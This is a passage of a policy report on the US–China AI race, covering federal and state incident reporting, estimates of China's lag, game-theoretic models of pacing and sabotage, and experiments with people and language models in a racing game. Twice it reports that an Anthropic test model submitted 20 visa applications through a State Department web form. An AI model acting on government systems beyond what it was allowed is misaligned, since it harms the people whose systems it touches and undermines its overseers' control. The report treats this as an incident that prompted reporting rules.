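| California law, from January 2026 | Serious incidents, summaries of risk from models in internal use | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Serious incidents | A new state office |
| EU AI Act | Model documentation, serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office |
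| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | The evaluators and a committee of the company's board |

President Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any laboratory was then known to have used. The reports went to the Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports to China, so the officials who received them were involved in national strategy. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it never finished the rule. President Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and his administration ended the requirement to share safety test results, according to KSL's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself*.

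Voluntary testing survived the repeal. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give Commerce's testing centre access to major new models before release. The centre is best known as CAISI, from its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. This brings the test results closer to the people who set strategy. Some critics fear that officials will soften the findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and money. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

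Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a more direct route. The NSA runs secret tests of models' hacking ability and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then let the government use those models for up to 30 days before the first outside customers get them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release. Participation is still voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any power to license models.

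The NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it could compare a secret test of an American model with what it knows about a Chinese one. But the tests cover only hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A laboratory could lead in hacking but trail in automating its own research, and research automation would matter more for who is ahead next year. In September the White House had still not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on money from AI companies.

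Clayton's Super Intelligence Force could most easily combine laboratory reports with intelligence on China, because Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies. The force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. So far it collects reports of failures rather than measurements of capability. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 9 October 2026) reports that the administration took a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department web form.

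The task force called incident reporting a national security obligation for all AI companies but named no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Just over a week later, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) described mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering. Even under a firm rule, the government would learn little about its lead from these reports, because a laboratory with no incidents could be careful, lucky or less advanced than its rivals.

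California's law comes closer to what strategists need. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, typically every three months. These summaries cover systems the public has not seen, but they go to a state agency that mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. California may forward incident reports to the federal government. New York's law will require developers to report serious incidents to state officials within 72 hours.

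The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, including Chinese ones. The AI Office could therefore hold comparable documents from American and Chinese developers, but it must keep them confidential and does not set strategy for either government.

Embedded evaluators would see more than any of these bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. In the Accord, signed in September 2026, six companies also endorsed independent assessments that go to a committee of each company's board. No government official is listed as a recipient. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies only "believe" they "should" set up these controls, and that their one firm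 promise is to hold regular meetings. The people who will know most about America's unreleased models may therefore have no duty to share what they know with anyone who compares those models with China's.

### What a report from home leaves out

Even a complete report from every American laboratory would show only how advanced American AI is, not how far ahead it is. China's government likewise cannot measure its relative position from domestic reports. Chinese developers must file public generative AI services with the country's internet regulator, but that review mostly concerns content and does not cover American laboratories.

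A lead also depends on models that neither side has released. Analysts usually measure the Chinese lag by taking a Chinese model, finding the oldest American model that performs as well, and counting the months between the two releases. If laboratories finish models some time before they release them, the real lag is

lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time from finishing a model to releasing it. Suppose the lag between releases is six months. If American laboratories hold models back for three months and Chinese ones for one, the real lag is eight months. If the Americans hold back for one month and the Chinese for four, it is three.

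The American government can learn from confidential reports how long its laboratories hold a model before release, but it needs intelligence to learn the Chinese delay. Chinese laboratories have often released their weights quickly to win users, which suggests a short delay, but a government that wanted to hide its strength would keep its best model private. A leader that spends longer testing its models before release also looks closer to its rival on public scores than it is, so a president who sees only those scores could mistake caution for a shrinking lead.

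### Current estimates of China's lag

Evaluations published in mid-2026 gave conflicting evidence on whether America's AI lead over China was growing, steady or shrinking. In May CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models and concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which showed a fairly steady gap. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The British study covered only cyber tasks.

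The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. CAISI used nine tests, two of them secret, and the secret ones showed the largest gaps, according to takoekino.pro's Russian-language account, *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026). On a secret hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek about 32 percent. On a published test of advanced science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. Critics complain that nobody outside the government can reproduce the secret results. But developers can train on the questions in published tests, and a test on which both models score about 90 percent can't show much difference between them.

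The large gap on the hacking test and the British estimate of a short lag on cyber tasks may both be accurate. If American models climbed from 32 to 71 percent in half a year, a model that scores 32 percent is half a year behind them.

Estimates in percentages are harder to interpret because they can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily gave a still lower figure of 3 percent in October. But that autumn, Tom's Hardware cited Artificial Analysis index scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese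 models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model invents facts.

When an estimate of the lead is made matters as much as how it is made. In July, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which owns the newspaper he wrote for. By the autumn, American laboratories had released stronger models. Epoch AI, a research institute, then put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. Measured this way, the lead shrinks whenever the trailing country releases a strong model and jumps when the leading country does, so an estimate made in the week of a big release is a poor basis for policy.

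Sullivan's six-month estimate rests partly on chips. According to The Harvard Crimson, he believes China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. Test scores measure models that laboratories have already trained, while chips help determine the next ones, so the two can give different estimates of the lead. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on American competitiveness, agreed that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

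Most of the estimates given in months fall between four and eight. They agree fairly well given how different the methods are, but they all compare released models, so they could all be wrong by the same amount if one side is hiding more than the other.

### What a state gains from knowing alone

Armstrong and colleagues did not examine one-sided information, in which officials know the gap and the rival does not know that they do. The results below were calculated for this report from the rules of their 2013 model, with two states and an enmity of 1.

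When each state knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. Suppose the informed state has capability *x* and learns that its rival has *y*. The unaware rival still chooses a safety level of *y*/2, so its score is *y* − *y*/2, or *y*/2. The informed state wins if its own score, *x* − *s*, is slightly higher. It gets *s* from winning and nothing from losing, so it chooses the highest safety level that still wins, which is a hair below

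*s* = *x* − *y*/2

with a maximum of 1. A leader at 0.8 that secretly learns its rival is at 0.7 therefore chooses 0.8 − 0.35, or 0.45. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.4. If both states knew both capabilities, it would choose only 0.1, the size of the gap.

The same formula applies to a state that learns it is behind. With a capability of 0.5, it would normally choose a safety level of 0.25, score 0.25 and lose to a rival with a capability of 0.8, which scores 0.4. If it secretly learns the rival's capability, it can lower its safety to 0.1 (0.5 − 0.4) and win. A state with less than half its rival's capability cannot win even with no precautions.

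| Who knows what | Leader at 0.8, rival at 0.7 | Laggard at 0.5, rival at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only itself | Leader wins, safety 0.4, risk 60% | Rival wins, safety 0.4, risk 60% |
| Named state alone knows both | Leader wins, safety 0.45, risk 55% | Laggard wins, safety 0.1, risk 90% |
| Both know both | Leader wins, safety 0.1, risk 90% | Rival wins, safety 0.3, risk 70% |

Secret knowledge changes a state's safety level by (*x* − *y*/2) − *x*/2, which is half the gap. A state that learns it is ahead becomes more careful, and one that learns it is behind becomes less careful. Averaged over all capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if the informed state is ahead and 75 percent if it is behind. The risk is 67 percent when both states know only their own capability, and also when both know everything. In this model, then, confidential reporting lowers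 the risk of disaster if the country that builds it is ahead and raises that risk if the country is behind.

The danger depends on the enmity between the two sides. If the laggard considers losing less bad than a disaster, it may prefer to let a careful rival win. When the laggard's capability is 0.5 and the leader's is 0.8, a laggard that knows both values overtakes only if enmity is above 0.6.

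If the informed state is the leader, a leak undoes its gain. If both states realise that the secret is out before they commit themselves, the leader's safety falls from 0.45 to 0.1 and the risk rises from 55 to 90 percent. If only the rival realises, it cuts its own safety to just below 0.35 and wins, because the leader had planned to win by only a tiny margin. The risk is then 65 percent. If the informed state is the laggard, a leak lets the stronger state respond and win, and the risk falls from 90 to 70 percent.

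The narrow winning margin also means that a small error can lose the race. If the leader at 0.8 believes its rival is at 0.7 but the true figure is 0.72, the rival scores 0.36 against the leader's 0.35 and wins. Suppose the leader knows only that the rival is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. Its best choice is then to guard against the highest value and set its safety level at 0.4, the same level it would choose with no intelligence on the rival. Estimates of China's lag are about this vague, since they run from weeks to eight months and so cover everything from near parity to a clear lead. On this arithmetic, better estimates of the rival matter more to safety than another detailed report from the leader's own laboratories.

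California makes developers publish their safety plans and a report on each new model, and Chinese officials can read those as easily as American officials can. Publication therefore brings the race closer to the case where information is public, which is the worst case for a narrow leader in this example, while secret tests at the NSA bring it closer to the case where only one side has the information. But publication also lets outside experts check the claims, and a government that relies on secret reports has fewer ways to find out that it is wrong.

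### How confirmation can go wrong

A laboratory that wants lighter regulation benefits if officials believe China is close behind, while one that is raising money benefits from looking far ahead. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding ranking in July 2026, Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation. DeepSeek's own technical report placed V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whereas outside tests by CAISI put it nearer to the older GPT-5. An American laboratory that faces government testing might instead understate how well its model can hack, since a strong result brings a review.

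Washington has limited means to check the companies' claims. A report summarised by IANS in November 2026 argued that American efforts to stay ahead will depend on the companies' assurances until the government can assess advanced systems independently. CAISI's small budget supports that judgement, although the NSA has more resources. The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having its own political agenda. CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China, and a widening gap would make those restrictions look effective. Such a bias would not show that CAISI's eight-month estimate is wrong, and Epoch's later figure was only a month or two lower.

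The intelligence on China could fail in other ways. Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said DeepSeek's January 2025 model caught American intelligence agencies "off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. DeepSeek had published its earlier models openly, so the agencies may do worse against a secret programme.

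Some analysts also avoid writing assessments that contradict White House views because they fear retaliation, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in the autumn of 2026. Reuters's sources, two former officials and one current official, did not say which topics the analysts avoid, so this may not affect AI at all. But the White House has taken a public position on AI in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, whose first sentence says that the United States "continues to lead the world". A finding that China had caught up would contradict that claim, and a finding of a two-year lead would weaken the administration's case for hurrying, so the safest conclusion for an analyst is a narrow lead.

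In 1960 the American agencies argued about Soviet missiles inside joint estimates, and officials could see from the dissenting footnotes how much the agencies disagreed. That practice has weakened. Reuters reported that the CIA has stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the 18 intelligence agencies. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, said officials can now "pick their own lily pad to listen to". The CIA says it still participates fully, and a US official told Reuters that Clayton values the council. If he restores the joint assessments, an estimate of China's progress would face more criticism before it reached the president.

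Clayton's two jobs bring the evidence together but create a conflict of interest. He must estimate honestly how China is doing as intelligence director, and keep America ahead as head of the Super Intelligence Force, so an estimate that China is catching up would reflect on his own performance. Assigning the estimate to a separate team that isn't responsible for widening the gap would reduce this conflict.

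Estimates of the lead also become outdated quickly. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* and MeriTalk, the Super Intelligence Force has until early February 2027 to recommend how Washington should oversee AI, including how laboratories report incidents. Any estimate that its members start with in October will probably be out of date before they finish, so they would need a channel for updating it with every major release on either side.

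## 2025 and 2026: models of a leader that pauses, and experiments on people who are ahead

Officials who update their estimate of the lead with every major release can also reconsider their speed each time. Most earlier race models don't allow for that, because each side chooses its level of safety once or learns at a fixed rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, two competitors choose their speed at every moment and can pause and restart. Its main equilibrium is a formal version of the pacing that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for that month. Separate experiments have studied how people behave when they are ahead.

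### A race above a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. When a firm races, its capability therefore grows faster than the threshold, and when it pauses, the threshold catches up.

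There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once the firm crosses it, the hazard (the rate at which a disaster might strike) may jump and then grow the further above it the firm goes. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because systems already built above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

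The race has no finish line. Each firm earns profits continuously, and these rise with its own capability at a rate *α* (alpha) and fall with its rival's capability at a smaller rate, *β* (beta). Development costs nothing, so only the fear of a disaster can slow a firm down.

### When the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, the firms follow these rules:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
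- A firm that is ahead may race to a chosen distance above the threshold. It then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are already above it, they pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting would cost too much.

The follower's racing adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm's position. It also helps bring about the pause, because a leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is close behind.

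Whether this equilibrium exists depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, rising one. There are three regions:

- **Racing only**, if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).
- **Both racing and pacing**, if it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*.
- **Pacing only**, if it is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

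The borders come from comparing the danger avoided by slowing with the payoff lost. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each loses 1 − *g* in capability growth. Each unit lost lowers a firm's payoff by *α*, but the firm gets *β* back because its rival has slowed too. Pacing together is worthwhile if the danger avoided is greater than this net loss. A leader that slows alone gets nothing back, so the danger avoided must be greater than (1 − *g*)*α*.

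The table uses values from one of the worked examples in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), with the hazard held constant above the threshold. The payoffs are multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time. The column for pacing alone treats the lead as permanent.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Equilibrium |
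|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. The gain from racing can be small. In a similar example, a leader facing a rival that never stops racing gets 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. So in this region much depends on what each firm expects, and a credible signal could matter more than a change in the hazard.

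Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the table's example, the borders fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, so at a hazard of 0.3 the outcome changes from racing only to pacing only. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

Safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain if it raises the threshold faster. But if it only makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, it can lead the firms to race. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their deployment model.

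Firms that discover the danger late may also find that pausing is no longer worthwhile. With a hazard of 0.9, two equally capable firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold, where 1 is the capability a firm gains by racing for one unit of time. Farther from it, the wait for safety is so long and risky that both keep racing.

### A long lead is harder to give up

If the leader pauses in this model, the follower races until it catches up. A longer known lead can make the leader less safe here, whereas it made the leader safer in the 2013 model.

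Suppose that a leader has just reached the threshold and the hazard is 0.9. If it waits with a short lead, its rival soon catches up and both then pace, which is worth 0.40. A longer lead means a longer wait, during which the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits. By the model's payoffs, the leader waits only if its lead is less than about 0.29, and otherwise races forever. At a hazard of 0.6, nearer the lower border, the cutoff is about 0.04. Above the upper border, the leader waits whatever its lead, because racing is then so dangerous that slowing alone is better.

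The models disagree because they treat the lead differently. In the 2013 model, a leader could use its lead to work on safety and still win the prize. In the pacing model, being ahead is itself valuable, so a leader that is further ahead gives up more by waiting. American officials who see AI as a balance of power with no end point would be closer to the pacing model, and a report confirming a long lead might make them less willing to pause.

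### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm can always see its rival's capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a delay between building a model and releasing it. A new model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed lag, *L*, and earns profits and creates danger only after its release.

A firm that has promised to pace can use the lag to cheat. It can race unseen for a time *L* and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). When its rival finds out, the rival's only way to punish the cheat is to race too. Both then move at the same speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster strikes.

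Pacing fails at every lag in the racing-only region and survives any lag in the pacing-only region. Between those regions, it survives only lags up to a certain limit. In the table's example, the limit is about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, so near the lower border even brief secrecy would ruin an agreement. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

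*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. This is the opposite of the advice for a narrow lead in the 2013 model, where each team chose only once. When firms can respond to each other, information about progress lets them detect cheating.

The rival has to receive the information, though. A laboratory's confidential report to Washington does not reassure Beijing, which still sees the American model only when it is released. The channels that American agencies have built since 2023 can confirm a lead for one side, but they would need a counterpart that both sides trust to support pacing between countries.

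The model probably understates the danger of hidden work, because it treats AI systems as harmless until they are released. But the Anthropic AI model that submitted visa applications through a government website was still in testing when it did so.

### From firms to states

The players are firms that maximise profit, and the paper suggests only that its results "might also apply to US-China AI competition".

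A firm in this model counts a disaster only as the end of its profits. A government should also count the harm to its population, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that this would make pacing easier to support.

States may also care more about their rival's progress. If a rival's gain hurts a state almost as much as its own gain helps, *β* is close to *α*. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1.9 and *g* at 0.5, the lower border falls to 0.05 while the upper one stays at 1, so both racing and pacing are possible at nearly every hazard below 1. Intense rivalry makes joint restraint more attractive, because neither side gains much when both progress. But a state that expects its rival to race still has reason to race. The main problem for the United States and China would then be trusting each other to hold back.

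### What a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dated November 2026, models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each extra month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. By the same formula, a six-month lead gives it a chance of about 44 percent.

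In the paper's model, a racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as the industry would require if it decided as a whole. The reward for speed accounts for about nine-tenths of the laboratory's requirement. This result is partly built in, because the paper sets the value of a head start at whatever makes three laboratories spend half their computing power on research.

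One laboratory that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds every laboratory. Its rivals may slow a little or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps. In the baseline case, a small act of restraint by one laboratory doesn't change its rivals' speed.

Requiring safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, but by less than one might expect, because laboratories respond by putting all their remaining computing power into research. If every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

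The three laboratories are identical and each keeps the same research share throughout, so in equilibrium none is ahead. The model shows why they want a lead but not what they would do with one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, has a similar limit, since its firms also decide only once. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. As in the 2013 model, a national lead would then lead to less caution if several laboratories shared it.

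### Sabotage of a visible leader

A rival that sees a leader pulling away can speed up, but it can also attack the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that, as with nuclear deterrence, neither superpower can safely make a bid for dominance if each can cripple the other's AI projects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes both this idea and a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as ways to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

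In the pacing model, the only punishment for cheating is a race, which the cheat enters with its hidden lead intact. Sabotage would be a stronger punishment if it wiped out that lead as soon as the rival discovered it, and both then raced. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing would then survive a lag of about 1.2 instead of 0.61. In the model, therefore, the threat of sabotage could make up for poor visibility.

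But a state that can punish cheating can also attack an honest leader. In the two-state example from the start of the report, with enmity at 0.5, a laggard gets 0.5 if the leader wins carefully and 0.43 if it wins by cutting corners. If a successful attack makes the two states level again and both then cut corners, the laggard gets 0.64, a gain of 0.14 against a careful leader and 0.21 against a careless one. If the attack has an even chance of working, it benefits the laggard only if the expected loss from retaliation is below about 0.07 against a careful leader or 0.11 against a careless one, so visible caution gives a leader some protection.

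When enmity is 0.9, the protection nearly disappears. The gains are 0.37 against a careful leader and 0.38 against a careless one, because the laggard fears losing whether or not the winner's technology is safe.

One objection to relying on this kind of deterrence is that it is unclear how long a lead would have to be to justify an attack. Another is that an attack on a data centre destroys computers but not copies of a model stored elsewhere.

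Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would attack the other over AI, but they explain why the one that is behind might be frightened enough to try. Some analysts expect very advanced AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence used them, and others think that spies would soon erase any advantage. Both arguments weaken the case for striking a leader, but Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

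Secret sabotage adds another danger, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already penetrated its systems, and both sides could then expect to win. Deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do, but covert attacks depend on secrecy.

A leader that opens its laboratories to inspection makes pacing easier to verify, but it also shows its rival how far ahead it is and perhaps what to sabotage. The pacing model doesn't include sabotage, so the argument for openness based on it leaves out this risk.

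### An experiment on people who were ahead

All these models assume that the competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a simple race online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338.

Each player ran a company and competed against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

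Players also earned points in each round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, winners, but not losers, risked a setback that would erase everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

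These rules reward a narrow lead. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60 percent and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. One Unsafe move is enough to win and raises the expected score to 103 points, because the chance of a setback is about 7 percent. With nine Unsafe moves, the expected score falls to about 49. So a player who is half a step ahead of a cautious rival does best by playing Safe too.

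The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

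Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the choices. The clearest pattern was imitation, with players much more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The evidence on being ahead is weaker. In their fullest model, each extra step of lead lowered the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048). The reduction was 0.238 (p = 0.113) without a control for the player's first move, and 0.286 (p = 0.064) in a third model, which they had planned in advance. The three estimates are fairly similar in size, but only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

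That estimate also applies only to players who had chosen Safe in the previous round against a rival who had done the same. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest model gives the effect of one more step of lead in each situation:

| Previous round | Change in log-odds | Change in odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
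| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

The reversal comes mainly from one term, +0.466, for players whose own last move was Unsafe. Since players chose Unsafe in 58 percent of decisions, most of them were probably in the lower half of the table most of the time. In a simpler model that averages over all four situations, players who were further ahead were slightly, but not significantly, more likely to choose Unsafe. The study's general statement that being ahead reduces unsafe play is therefore too strong, and should be limited to pairs who were already being careful.

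Winners were also less safe than losers, by 16 percentage points on average. Unsafe moves are faster, so they help put a player ahead. The effect of a lead is hard to measure because the researchers didn't assign leads at random. Players who were ahead had often got there by taking risks, and may have been people who would take risks anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates show associations and not causes.

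### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. They first reran the most complete regression on the original human data and got almost identical numbers, including −0.295 for the effect of being ahead. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the result on new people.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent, humans 56 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. Winning models were about 20 percentage points less safe than losing ones, similar to the gap among humans. But the effect of being ahead was weak in several models and reversed in some. It was impossible to estimate in others because they nearly always made the same choice.

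The models' instructions affected their choices more than their position in the race did. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, the leader chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time and the last-place player 33 percent. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often than last-place players, 63 percent to 50 percent. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position unless the prompt told it to be cautious.

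Pham and colleagues also tested whether a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. If a model fails to track that it is ahead, its choices can't be a response to its lead. Anyone who uses language models to rehearse how a government would respond should first test whether the model can follow the game, and should expect the wording of the assigned role to determine much of the result.

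### From paid volunteers to cabinets

The volunteers were mostly young adults, 44 percent of them from South Africa, playing for a few pounds. Nationality did not significantly predict their choices. The small payments and the mix of nationalities are probably not the most serious obstacles to applying the results to governments.

A bigger obstacle is that a setback in the game hurts only the winner, so a leader who plays Safe is protecting its own prize. A disaster with advanced AI could harm the loser too, and an official who presses on would be risking other people's lives as well as the country's lead. The game can't show whether that would make people more careful. The players also know exactly how many steps each has taken, whereas officials argue about whether the lead is weeks or months.

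Cabinets also decide as groups, with advice from organisations with their own interests. No player in the online race faced pressure like that which the Air Force and Congress put on McNamara.

The experiment still gives reason to doubt that competitors slow down once they understand that the danger is greater, because raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no visible difference. The finding that players copied a rival's unsafe moves is more likely to carry over to governments, since it was the strongest pattern in the data and the United States reacted in a similar way to Sputnik. It is less certain how a government would treat a confirmed lead, because the experimental result on leads is fragile and comes from leads that players had earned by taking risks.

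Role-played crises, such as the AI races in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, resemble government decision-making more closely than an online game does. But counting their outcomes can't isolate the effect of a lead, because teams that get ahead may differ from the others in skill or daring.

A stronger test would give a randomly chosen team a head start, tell only that team about it in half of the games, and make a disaster harm both sides. Serving officials could play the games in groups, using estimates of the rival that are sometimes wrong. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest longer races with monitoring, commitments and agreed slowdowns, which would also test whether people can reach the pacing equilibrium.

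## 2022 to 2026: what Washington did with its lead over China

American policy since 2022 comes close to an experiment in what a government does with a lead in AI. Officials in two administrations believed the United States was ahead of China and sometimes said by how much. Their estimates fell from a couple of years to a few months, then rose slightly.

From 2022 to 2026, Washington repeatedly restricted China's access to chips and asked American laboratories for more information and testing, but it never required them to slow down. The table compares what officials said about the lead with what they did at about the same time.

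| Date | Officials' view of the lead | Policy towards China | Policy at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2022 | Should be as large as possible | First broad controls on AI chips | Voluntary principles |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | A couple of years | Tighter chip controls | Order requiring safety reports |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Ahead, no figure | Joint pledge on nuclear decisions, then controls on memory chips | Safety order in force |
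| Jan 2025 | Shaken by DeepSeek | No immediate change | Safety order repealed |
| June–July 2025 | Three to six months | Sales of the H20 chip allowed again | Action Plan for winning the race |
| Dec 2025 | Ahead, no figure | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed | Order against state AI laws |
| May–June 2026 | Still the world leader | Agreement to hold AI talks | Voluntary testing before release, faster military use |
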